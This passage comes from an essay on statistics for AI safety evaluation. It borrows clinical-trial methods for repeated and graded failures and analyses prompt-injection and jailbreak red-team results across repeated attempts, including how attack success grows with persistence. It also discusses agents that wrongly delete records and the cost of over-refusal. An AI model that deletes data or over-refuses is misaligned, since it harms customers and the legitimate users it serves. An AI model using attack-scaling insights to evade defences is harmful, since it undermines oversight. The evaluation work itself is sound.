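SAVVY's 2024 summary reports that errors in estimating risk often do not cancel out when two groups are compared, even when the same method is used for both. Within individual trials, Kaplan-Meier understated the ratio of the two groups' risks by up to a factor of four. The simple share overstated it by up to a factor of three, although it did well on average. Such errors can happen partly because treatments also change the competing events. Similarly, an assistant that hands more conversations to human staff has fewer chances to fail, and censoring the handovers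 hides this difference.

AI evaluators can use the simple share in a scripted test where every conversation runs to the same length, because nothing is censored early. Live logs contain completed tasks, takeovers and cut-off records, so they require the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which is available in free software, including the project's own package. None of the six guidelines from drug regulators that the project reviewed mentions competing events.

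### What happens after the first failure

All of these methods use data only up to the first failure in a conversation, so they don't measure whether the system recovered, whether it failed again or how serious each failure was.

Models may often return to safe behaviour after a failure. After *SaFeR-Steer*'s training, 32% of the smaller model's dialogues contained an unsafe reply, but only 2.6% had a failure in the final turn. For the original model, the figures were 82% and 56%. The trained model failed less often and usually recovered when it did fail, but a survival curve shows only the first improvement.

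To count repeated failures, an evaluator can use the mean cumulative function, which is the average number of failures per conversation up to a given turn. Its estimate is

M(t) = sum over turns u up to t of (all failures at u / conversations still running at u).

Unlike Kaplan-Meier, this method keeps a conversation in the count after it fails. Suppose the four conversations that fail in the ten-conversation example all continue to turn 20. If none fails again, M(20) is 1/10 + 2/9 + 1/8, or 0.45 failures per conversation. If the conversation that failed at turn 3 fails again at turns 9, 10, 11 and 13, M(20) rises to 0.95, while the survival curve stays the same.

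Evaluators need to decide in advance whether consecutive bad replies count as one failure or several. They also need to check whether a few conversations account for most of the failures. Here, one conversation accounted for five of the eight.

Competing events matter for this function too, because a conversation that has ended cannot fail again. The formula above treats early endings as censoring. Ghosh and Lin's version multiplies each term by the estimated probability that a conversation is still running. *Adjudication of Hospitalizations and Deaths in the IRONMAN Trial of Intravenous Iron* uses this method to plot repeated hospital admissions in a heart-failure trial. It also reports both the number of events and the number of patients who had at least one, and AI evaluators could easily do the same.

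### Comparing repeated failures between two systems

Regression models for repeated events estimate how much a treatment, or a new version of a system, changes the failure rate. The Andersen-Gill model extends the Cox model to count every event. Its basic form assumes that earlier events do not affect the risk of later ones, given the measured factors. This is doubtful for conversations, where one bad reply can make the next more likely. The Lin-Wei-Yang-Ying model estimates the ratio of the average event rates without that assumption, and adjusts the margin of error for how strongly events cluster in the same patient or conversation.

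A joint frailty model also gives each patient an unobserved level of risk that affects both hospital admissions and death. *Marginal hazard ratio estimates in joint frailty models for heart failure trials* (Toenges and Jahn‐Eimermacher, 2019) shows that the simpler Andersen-Gill model gives the same estimate in large samples if the treatment does not affect death. The estimates can differ when it does, because the treatment then changes which patients remain alive to be admitted again. An AI system would have the equivalent problem if a new version changed which conversations continue, for example by refusing the riskiest users early.

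The CHARM-Preserved trial shows how much the choice between counting only first events and counting all events can matter. It compared the drug candesartan with a placebo in 3,023 patients with a form of heart failure that often leads to repeated hospital admissions. Rogers, Pocock and McMurray reanalysed the trial in *Analysing recurrent hospitalizations in heart failure* (2014), counting admissions for heart failure and deaths from cardiovascular causes.

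| Analysis | Ratio, candesartan to placebo | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first admission or death | 0.86 | 0.74 to 1.00 | 0.050 |
| All admissions and deaths | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.003 |

Candesartan cut the hazard of a first event by 14%, though this result was borderline. It clearly reduced the rate of all events, by 25%. The analysis of all events used a negative binomial model, which allows some patients to have much higher event rates than others. Most of the benefit came from fewer admissions. Candesartan did not significantly reduce cardiovascular deaths, according to a later review, *Breakthroughs in the treatment of heart failure*.

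Rogers and Pocock (2013), in *Statistical methodology for recurrent events*, also found that counting repeated admissions in several major heart-failure trials showed a larger benefit and gave more statistical power than counting only the first, even after allowing for deaths. The same may not hold for AI systems. A new version might prevent many isolated failures but get stuck more often when it does fail. The total count would then show a smaller improvement than the first-failure analysis, or none. Because either analysis can show the larger improvement, the evaluator should choose the main one before seeing the results.

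### When the first failure is the right measure

The time to the first failure is the better main measure when the harm cannot be undone. Once an agent has sent a customer's passwords to a stranger, its later good behaviour does not help that customer, and a second leak of the same passwords does little further harm. It is also the natural measure when the company would stop the system at the first failure, because in use the system would not run past that point.

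The number of failures is more informative than the time to the first one when each failure adds a little harm, as with flattery. Two assistants that first flatter a deluded user at the same turn would get the same time to first failure, even if one did it only once and the other continued for the rest of the conversation.

A survival curve that mixes minor and serious failures can hide the serious ones. If an agent opens a file outside its folder at turn 2 and deletes a database at turn 15, the curve includes only the failure at turn 2. The simplest remedy is to plot a separate curve for irreversible failures and keep observing each conversation after a minor failure. An evaluator who needs a single result can instead rank failures by severity.

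## Combine failures of different severity

Suppose a company tests two versions of an agent that manages customer accounts, with 10,000 episodes each, and classifies each episode by its worst failure. This example ignores sampling error.

| Worst failure in the episode | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Grave: deletes customer records | 2 | 10 |
| Moderate: pays a wrong refund | 50 | 40 |
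| Minor: opens a file outside its folder | 400 | 200 |
| None | 9,548 | 9,750 |

The company can combine these counts in four ways.

| Method | Old version | New version | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count any failure | 4.5% of episodes | 2.5% | New |
| Weight by severity (minor 0.25, moderate 0.5, grave 1) | 0.0127 per episode | 0.0080 | New |
| Rank episodes from worst to least bad and compare them in pairs | Better in 2.4% of pairs | Better in 4.4% | New |
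| Set a limit for each class (5 grave, 100 moderate and 500 minor per 10,000) | Meets all three | Breaks the grave limit | Old |

The new version deletes customers' records five times as often, yet it looks safer by every method except the separate limits.

### Counting any failure

An any-failure rate that mixes different harms is what trial investigators call a composite endpoint, a single outcome that occurs if any of several events does. A wider definition means more patients have an event, so the trial can be smaller and shorter. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues, 2023) gives three questions for judging a composite: whether its components matter about equally to patients, whether they occur about equally often, and whether the treatment affects them to a similar degree. For the agent above, the answer to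 all three is no.

The DREAM trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows what can go wrong when failures of different severity are combined. Investigators gave the drug or a placebo to 5,269 adults at high risk of diabetes and followed them for a median of three years (Gerstein, Yusuf and colleagues, 2006, *Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes in patients*). The main outcome was a composite of developing diabetes or dying.

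| Outcome | Rosiglitazone | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death (the composite) | 306 (11.6%) | 686 (26.0%) |
| Heart failure (not in the composite) | 14 (0.5%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues point out that the drug did not reduce deaths, although a reader could take the first row to mean that it did. Nearly all of the benefit was in diabetes, the more common and less serious component. Dagenais, Diaz and colleagues report in *Effects of ramipril and rosiglitazone on cardiovascular and renal* that the hazard of heart failure was about seven times as high with the drug, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 31 because there were so few cases.

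Adding heart failure to the composite would not have helped, because the result would have been almost the same. The totals would have been at most 320 for the drug and at least 686 for the placebo.

In *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues reviewed 114 heart trials from 2002 and 2003 to check how common this problem is. Eleven doctors sorted the components of the composite end points into five classes by importance to patients. In the untreated or comparison groups, the median event rate was between 3.3% and 3.7% for each of the three most serious classes, but 12.3% for moderate events and 8.0% for minor ones. Treatments reduced minor events by 33% and deaths by 8%. Only 14% of the composites with enough data had components that were similar in both importance and treatment effect.

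The review excluded composites with toxicity or safety components, so it measures how composites can exaggerate a benefit. The same arithmetic applies to harms, because the most frequent event contributes most to the total.

Language models show a milder version of the problem. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had labelled wrong answers "high-risk" if they could lead to meaningful harm and "unsafe" if they directly supported an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. The models answered once with material from a single search of a radiology website and once with a report from a multi-step search.

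| Share of answers | Single search | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| High-risk | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| High-risk or unsafe, and given with high confidence | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The multi-step search reduced errors overall but slightly increased high-risk ones. That increase is only about 1.4 questions per model, so it could be chance. The rise in confident high-risk errors is better evidence that total and high-risk errors can move in opposite directions. But both fell when the models instead received short explanations written by clinicians who knew the answers. Wrong answers went from 26.5% without added material to 5.9%, and high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%.

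### Weighting failures by severity

The obvious remedy is to make grave failures count for more. Rabanser and colleagues do this with the usual engineering definition of risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size:

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × mean severity of the tasks with a violation.

An AI judge, GPT-4o, reads the record of each task, checks it against a list of rules and rates any errors from 0 to 10. The ratings become weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A task with several violations gets the weight of its worst one, so that many small errors cannot outweigh a severe one.

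An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. An agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. The equal scores are correct only if one high-severity violation is as bad as four low-severity ones. In the judge's instructions, wrong output and recoverable failures are at the low end of the scale, and destroying data is at the top. Many companies would accept far more than four wrong outputs to avoid losing a database.

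Rabanser and colleagues also report the two parts of the score separately, which distinguishes these agents. Compliance, the share of tasks without a violation, is 0.99 for the first agent and 0.96 for the second. The harm score, 1 minus the mean severity of the tasks with a violation, is 0 for the first agent and 0.75 for the second.

The harm score is misleading on its own, because an agent can improve it by committing more minor violations. Suppose the first agent still commits high-severity violations in 1% of tasks but also commits low-severity violations in another 4%. Its mean severity drops from 1 to 0.4, so its harm score rises from 0 to 0.6, even though its overall safety score falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

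On the simulated customer-service tasks, the most capable models from each company had the highest compliance, and recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation for every model was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund. These results cover only 26 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues list human checks of the judge's ratings as future work. With five runs per task, a severe failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear.

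They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average hides rare catastrophes. If safety were a fourth component with equal weight, an agent that began to cause the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 points out of 1. They propose instead a hard constraint against any decline in safety. However, their safety score is itself an average over tasks, so the same objection applies, though less strongly.

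The main difficulty is choosing the weights. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, say that trial investigators have seldom used weighted outcomes, partly because weights are hard to agree on. An evaluator can avoid some of the argument by calculating the weight at which the conclusion changes. In the opening example, the new version has 200 fewer minor failures, 10 fewer moderate ones and 8 more grave ones. If a moderate failure counts as two minor ones, the new version is safer only if a grave failure counts as fewer than 27.5 minor ones. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that deleting a customer's records is worse than opening 28 wrong files.

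### Ranking failures with the win ratio

Pocock and colleagues introduced the win ratio in 2012 to give priority to the worst outcomes without assigning weights. For AI episodes, it works as follows.

1. List the failures from worst to least bad.
2. Compare every episode of the new version with every episode of the old one, using only the turns that both episodes reached.
3. Look at the worst failure first. The episode that avoided it, or avoided it for longer, wins.
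4. If neither episode had that failure, move to the next one on the list. If nothing on the list separates them, the pair is a tie.
5. Divide the new version's wins by its losses.

Suppose the list has two failures, deleting records and opening a private file. The new version has three episodes. It runs for 20 turns without a failure in N1. N2 also lasts 20 turns, and the new version opens a private file at turn 4. The log of N3 stops after 8 turns without a failure. The old version has two episodes of 20 turns. It deletes records at turn 12 of O1 and opens a private file at turn 10 of O2.

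| Pair | Turns compared | What decides it | Result for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1, O1 | 20 | O1 deletes records | Win |
| N1, O2 | 20 | O2 opens a file | Win |
| N2, O1 | 20 | O1 deletes records | Win |
| N2, O2 | 20 | N2 opens a file earlier | Loss |
| N3, O1 | 8 | Nothing by turn 8 | Tie |
| N3, O2 | 8 | Nothing by turn 8 | Tie |

The new version has three wins and one loss, so the win ratio is 3. N2 beats O1, even though N2 failed much earlier, because opening a file is less serious than deleting records. Comparing their times to first failure would have favoured O1.

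In a scripted test, the evaluator can also limit comparisons to episodes that used the same script. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar version of the method for patients matched by risk.

The result depends heavily on how long the episodes last. If the test had stopped at turn 10, nobody would have seen O1 delete the records. The new version would then have one win and two losses, for a win ratio of 0.5 instead of 3. If N3 had continued to turn 20 without a failure, both ties would have become wins and the ratio would be 5.

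The win ratio is also weak because it ignores ties. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) illustrates this with TRILUMINATE, a trial of a device that repairs a heart valve.

| Level | Wins for the device | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 |
| Large improvement in a quality-of-life score | 6,516 | 2,128 |
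| Total | 11,348 | 7,643 |

The win ratio of 1.48 leaves out 11,634 tied pairs. Counting each tie as half a win and half a loss gives the win odds, which is 1.28. The device also lost more pairs than it won on hospital admissions. Its good result came from the quality-of-life score, the least serious level. Patients knew whether they had received the device, which may have influenced their answers.

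Ajufo and colleagues prefer the win odds in most cases. Pocock and colleagues think the win odds lacks insight, and recommend reporting the win ratio together with the win difference (the percentage of pairs won minus the percentage lost). The win difference seems more useful for AI evaluation, since an evaluator can calculate it for each level and see which kind of failure produced the result. In TRILUMINATE, it was 0.8 percentage points for death or surgery, −3.0 for hospital admissions and 14.4 for quality of life.

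The most serious problem for AI safety is that the ranking applies only within each pair, so every win counts the same in the total, whether it comes from a deletion or a file. In the opening example, with each episode ranked by its worst failure, the new version's win ratio is 1.83 despite its extra deletions. Grave failures decide fewer than 2% of the pairs that are not ties, and minor failures decide most of the rest.

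The win ratio works better when the worst outcome is common. In one trial that Pocock and colleagues discuss, about half of the comparison group died. People evaluating AI systems could use the win ratio for adversarial tests that cause many severe failures, but not for ordinary use, where such failures are rare. The win ratio also only compares two systems, so it cannot show that either is safe enough to release.

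### A separate limit for each severity class

Aviation regulators sort failures by severity and set a lower maximum probability for each more serious class, instead of adding different harms together. These are the FAA's limits for large aircraft, averaged over flight hours.

| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, or injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
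| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter. If we treat the limits as weights, which regulators did not design them to be, a catastrophic failure counts as much as 10,000 major ones. By contrast, in Rabanser and colleagues' scheme, a failure in the most serious class counts as much as four in the least serious. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 for minor, moderate and grave failures, the new version of the account agent would look about four times as dangerous as the old one.

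With separate limits, a system cannot make up for grave failures by having fewer mild ones. *ADMITBench* applies the same principle to individual pieces of advice from an AI system in an industrial plant. Its software checks, among other things, whether the evidence supports the proposed action, whether the system has the authority to propose it and whether the physical consequences are acceptable. Only actions that pass every check get an overall score and are ranked by usefulness.

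Limits depend on correct severity labels, especially when minor failures greatly outnumber grave ones. If the judge mislabels 1% of the old version's 400 minor failures as grave, it adds four false deletions to the two real ones, and the total of six exceeds the limit of five. As with flagged turns, the remedy is to check every failure labelled grave, and a sample of the rest, a second time.

A limit also doesn't measure how far a system is above or below it. With the limits in the opening example, a version with 5 grave failures and 499 minor ones would pass, while a version with no grave failures and 501 minor ones would fail, though few people would choose the first version over the second. This is a good reason to make limits on grave harms absolute and treat limits on minor harms as targets.

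### Trading one harm against another

Limits alone are not enough for every decision, because reducing one harm often increases another. In DREAM, the rosiglitazone group had 380 fewer cases of diabetes or death and 12 more cases of heart failure. Counting only these outcomes, that is a good exchange unless a case of heart failure is worse than about 32 cases of diabetes, which someone has to judge.

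The usual trade-off in AI is between harmful actions and over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests. A safety score that counts only harmful actions rewards refusal. In the customer-service test, Rabanser and colleagues rightly tell the judge not to penalise an agent for refusing a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. But an agent that refused every request would also break none of the rules, and only its task success rate would show the problem.

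Suppose the company changes the old version so that it deletes records in 1 episode in 10,000 instead of 2, but wrongly refuses 1,000 requests instead of 200. Both versions meet the limit on grave failures, so the company needs another way to choose between them. The change prevents one deletion but adds 800 refusals. If each refusal means a customer spends five minutes on the phone, that is about 67 hours of customers' time. The change may not be worthwhile if the company can restore the records from a backup in an hour, but it probably is if the records are lost for good.

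Refusals differ in severity too. Refusing to rewrite an email is a nuisance, but refusing to explain how to treat a severe allergic reaction could be fatal. The evaluator should therefore sort refusals by their consequences, like other failures, and count the dangerous ones toward the limit for grave harms. Declining to act is sometimes correct, however. *ADMITBench* counts holding, verifying and escalating to a person as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority.

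The most practical approach is to apply absolute limits to grave harms first, then use weights to choose among the systems that meet them. The weights matter less here because they cover only harms that people are willing to trade off against each other. The evaluator should still publish the count for each class of failure, including refusals, because other users may need different weights. A hospital that can easily pass a refused question to a nurse can tolerate more refusals than a helpline with nobody on duty at night.

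## Combine repeated attempts at the same task

A language model can handle the same request safely nine times and fail on the tenth, so evaluators often run each task more than once. They then have to combine the attempts, usually with one of these measures:

- pass@k: the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k: the probability that all k attempts succeed.
- worst-of-k: the expected lowest safety score among k attempts. For pass/fail scores, with a safe attempt counted as a success, this equals pass^k.

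*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces pass@k to the paper on Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, and suits a company whose agent has to get the same job right every time.

### Estimates from a limited number of runs

If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimators are

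pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The estimators go through every group of k runs that the evaluator could have picked from the n. Pass@k is the share of groups with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with no failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs leaves out both failures, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%.

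| k | pass@k | pass^k | Shortcut for pass^k (0.8 to the power k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 62.2% | 64% |
| 3 | 100% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 2.2% | 16.8% |

The last column shows the observed success rate raised to the power k, a shortcut that is simpler than the standard estimator but biased. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 16.8%. Over many sets of ten runs, the standard estimator averages 16.8%, but the shortcut averages 28.7%, because a lucky set raises the eighth power more than an unlucky set lowers it. The matching shortcut for pass@k is too low on average, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations that it is biased.

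An unbiased estimator can still be far off for a single task. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97.5%, and so with a pass^8 from 0.2% to 82%. The standard estimator works best when n is well above k and the results are averaged over many tasks, because the errors tend to cancel. It also gives exactly zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. For this reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran each business task 20 times, reports the shortcut instead. The shortcut separates agents that sometimes succeed from those that never do, but it overstates their reliability.

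For safety scores on a scale, the evaluator can sort the n scores from lowest to highest and calculate

worst-of-k = sum over i of (i-th lowest score × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)).

If ten runs score 1, 4 and eight 9s, the mean is 7.7 and the worst-of-3 score, which is the average minimum across all sets of three runs, is 5.4. The lowest of all ten scores is 1, but an evaluator who ran the task only three times would miss that run 70% of the time. Comparing raw minimums is therefore unfair to a system that has had more runs, while worst-of-3 compares systems at the same number of attempts.

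These formulas require independent attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises evaluators who count the test cases run on one program as separate attempts. A safety evaluator would make a similar mistake by treating single replies to 100 different prompts as 100 attempts at one prompt. Evaluators also need a rule for technical errors. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts them as unsuccessful attempts, which is cautious when success means finishing a job, but in an attack test it would count every crash as a successful defence.

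### What the attacker and the defender need

An attacker needs only one attempt to succeed, and a defender has to stop them all. The two probabilities add up to 1, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes for success and failure in general:

chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds = 1 − chance that the system stays safe in all k.

A safety evaluator can therefore report either pass@k for the attacker or pass^k for the defender. Reporting pass@k for the defender is a mistake. If the agent in the example was safe in 8 of 10 runs, the defender's estimated pass@3, the chance of at least one safe run in three, is 100%, even though the estimated chance of at least one unsafe run in three is 53%.

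Pass@k is also the right measure of whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as break into a computer network, because someone misusing the model can discard the failed attempts.

### Why a per-attempt average does not scale up

Calculating the risk of many attempts from the risk of one can give the wrong answer, as results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The published figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The middle column assumes that attempts are independent and that each has a 4.7% chance of success.

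| Attempts | Expected with equal risk | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has a risk of pᵢ per attempt, and the average of these risks is p, then

average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises. With ten attempts, raising a scenario's risk per attempt from 0% to 10% adds 65 percentage points to its chance of a successful attack, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 24. Two scenarios at 10% therefore average a 65% chance of a successful attack, while one at 0% and one at 20% average 45%, even though both pairs have the same average risk per attempt.

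If attackers had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, they would succeed in 4.7% of scenarios with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100. These results are close to all three published figures. Other combinations of success rates could fit as well, so this does not show that the remaining 37% of scenarios are safe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives direct evidence of concentration because it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and ten in the browser test. These results are for the model with extended thinking and no additional safeguards.

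| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |
| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 31% |

Attackers had almost the same success rate per attempt in the coding and computer-use tests, but they succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts worked, all in that one scenario. A developer might fix most of the computer-use problem by studying that scenario, while fixing the coding failures would take a broader effort.

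A safeguard can also improve one measure while worsening the other. When Anthropic added a filter that checks what the agent reads, the share of coding attacks on Claude Mythos 5 that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 of 40. Differences this small could be chance, but they are still a good reason to publish both measures.

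Jensen's inequality gives an upper limit only if the risk in each scenario stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from failed attempts becomes more likely to succeed, so the true risk could be higher than the scaled-up average.

### Newer results by number of attempts

Prompt-injection results have improved since Opus 4.5. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

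| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, expected with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

An attacker was less likely to succeed with 15 attempts against Opus 5 than with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two models rank in the same order at any number of attempts up to 15.

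The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts and the 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts come from different tests, so the drop does not measure progress. Anthropic retired the older benchmark after several of its models scored at or near the maximum.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports attack success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's version of the Gray Swan benchmark, which has 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the version that Anthropic used, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, even though both allow 15 attempts.

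The type of task can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a coding test with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

### Two measures in one system card

The GPT-6 Astra card aggregates its two main kinds of attack test differently. In the multi-turn jailbreak test, attackers try over several turns to get harmful help. If they get n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n, which is pass^n for the defender. OpenAI plots this against the number of attempts and reports that Astra improved on earlier models. The test leaves out OpenAI's production safeguards, so it measures the model rather than the whole service.

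OpenAI averages the defender's success over all queries in its internal test of prompt injections from third-party content. This average rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction.

The per-query average doesn't show how well Astra would hold up against someone who keeps trying. If attempts are independent and each scenario's risk is fixed, then with an average of 0.21%, the share of scenarios with a successful attack within 100 attempts could be anywhere from 0.21% to 19%. The low end applies if the attack always works in a few scenarios and never in the others, and the high end applies if every scenario is equally risky. For the earlier rate of 3.77%, the range is 3.77% to 98%.

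Astra's risk is about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's in the Gray Swan figures, which count any success within 15 attempts. A reader who saw only the 18-fold reduction would expect a much bigger improvement against persistent attackers. Some of the difference arises because the tests use different attacks and scenarios.

The number of attempts in a test description can also mislead readers about what the published success rate measures. In a browser test of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). But the 1.4% success rate Anthropic published for the model with improved safeguards is the share of individual attacks that worked. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be much higher.

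### Why three samples per prompt are too few

Repeated attempts matter even when nobody is attacking the system. In Broadwater's stress test, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three replies at the least random setting. With more samples, many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models that had similar scores at first.

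Three samples often miss infrequent failures. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of producing three safe replies in a row. The chance of seeing no failure falls to 36% with 20 samples and 8% with 50. Broadwater found that the estimates for most prompts settled after about 20 to 50 samples.

Testing with few samples systematically underestimates the share of prompts that can fail, but not the average failure rate per reply. Every reply to a prompt has the same chance of failing, so the failure rate measured over three replies is noisy but right on average. Broadwater's conclusion that few samples lead to systematic underestimates therefore applies only to the share of prompts that can fail.

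The distinction affects how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of model calls among prompts. With 3,000 calls, one reply to each of 3,000 prompts usually gives the best estimate of the average failure rate, because replies to the same prompt resemble one another. Fifty replies to each of 60 prompts are better for finding prompts on which the model occasionally fails, but they cover far fewer topics. An evaluator can also start with a few replies to every prompt and then collect more replies on the most dangerous topics, as long as the average gives each prompt its original weight.

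The four models in this study, GPT-4o and three smaller open ones, are all well behind current systems. Failures included incoherent replies as well as harmful ones. The rates are therefore a poor guide to newer models, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

### Predicting the risk of 1,000 attempts from 100

The standard estimators cannot estimate risk for more attempts than were run, and running every request 1,000 times is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to extrapolate from fewer runs. It assumes that the risk per attempt varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The method has three steps.

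1. Attack each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the values of α and β that make these counts most likely.
3. Predict the success rate for a larger number of attempts, N, with

rate at N = 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n / N)^α.

Suppose attackers succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% for 1,000 attempts, and if α is 0.2, it predicts 75%. A smaller α means that more of the remaining requests have almost no risk, so extra attempts achieve less. (The paper's discussion at one point has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are consistent.)

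Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6 points in the worst of the 12 combinations. A simpler method that scales up each request's observed success rate was off by 12.04 points on average.

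The simpler method goes wrong because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never produce one. A request with a 0.5% risk of failure per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000. Scaling up each request's observed rate therefore underestimates the system's risk, while scaling up one overall average, as in the Opus 4.5 example, overestimates it.

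The number of attempts also changed which attack looked stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Augmentation succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, Augmentation's success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A developer who tested only single attempts would have prioritized defending against ADV-LLM, the weaker attack over many attempts.

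The method can also be used in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. For one combination, Feng and colleagues predicted that attackers would reach a 95% success rate after 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. For two others, they predicted 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

These results are encouraging, but the attacks succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts in every combination, so the method may do worse on systems that attackers rarely break. It also assumes every request has some risk, so its predicted rate always rises toward 100%.

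This assumption can matter a lot, as we can see from the Opus 4.5 figures. A Beta distribution that matches the published rates at 1 and 100 attempts gives about 28% at ten attempts, compared with the published 33.6%, and about 84% at 1,000. The invented benchmark in which 37% of scenarios are completely safe fits the ten-attempt figure better, but its rate stays at 63% however long the attacker continues. We would need data from more attempts to tell which prediction is closer.

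Judge errors also accumulate in the extrapolation. For Llama 3.1 8B under the Augmentation attack, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. A person should check the recorded successes for requests where the attack succeeded only once or twice, because a few false positives there can change the fitted curve.

### How many attempts are realistic

Anthropic describes its tests with 200 attempts as deliberately permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Feng and colleagues make the opposing point that attackers can automate thousands of attempts. Both can be right, because the realistic number of attempts depends on who is attacking and what can stop them.

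If the company blocks attackers once it detects them, the chance of detection matters more than any fixed number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a block with probability d. Then

chance of success before a block = p / (p + d − p × d).

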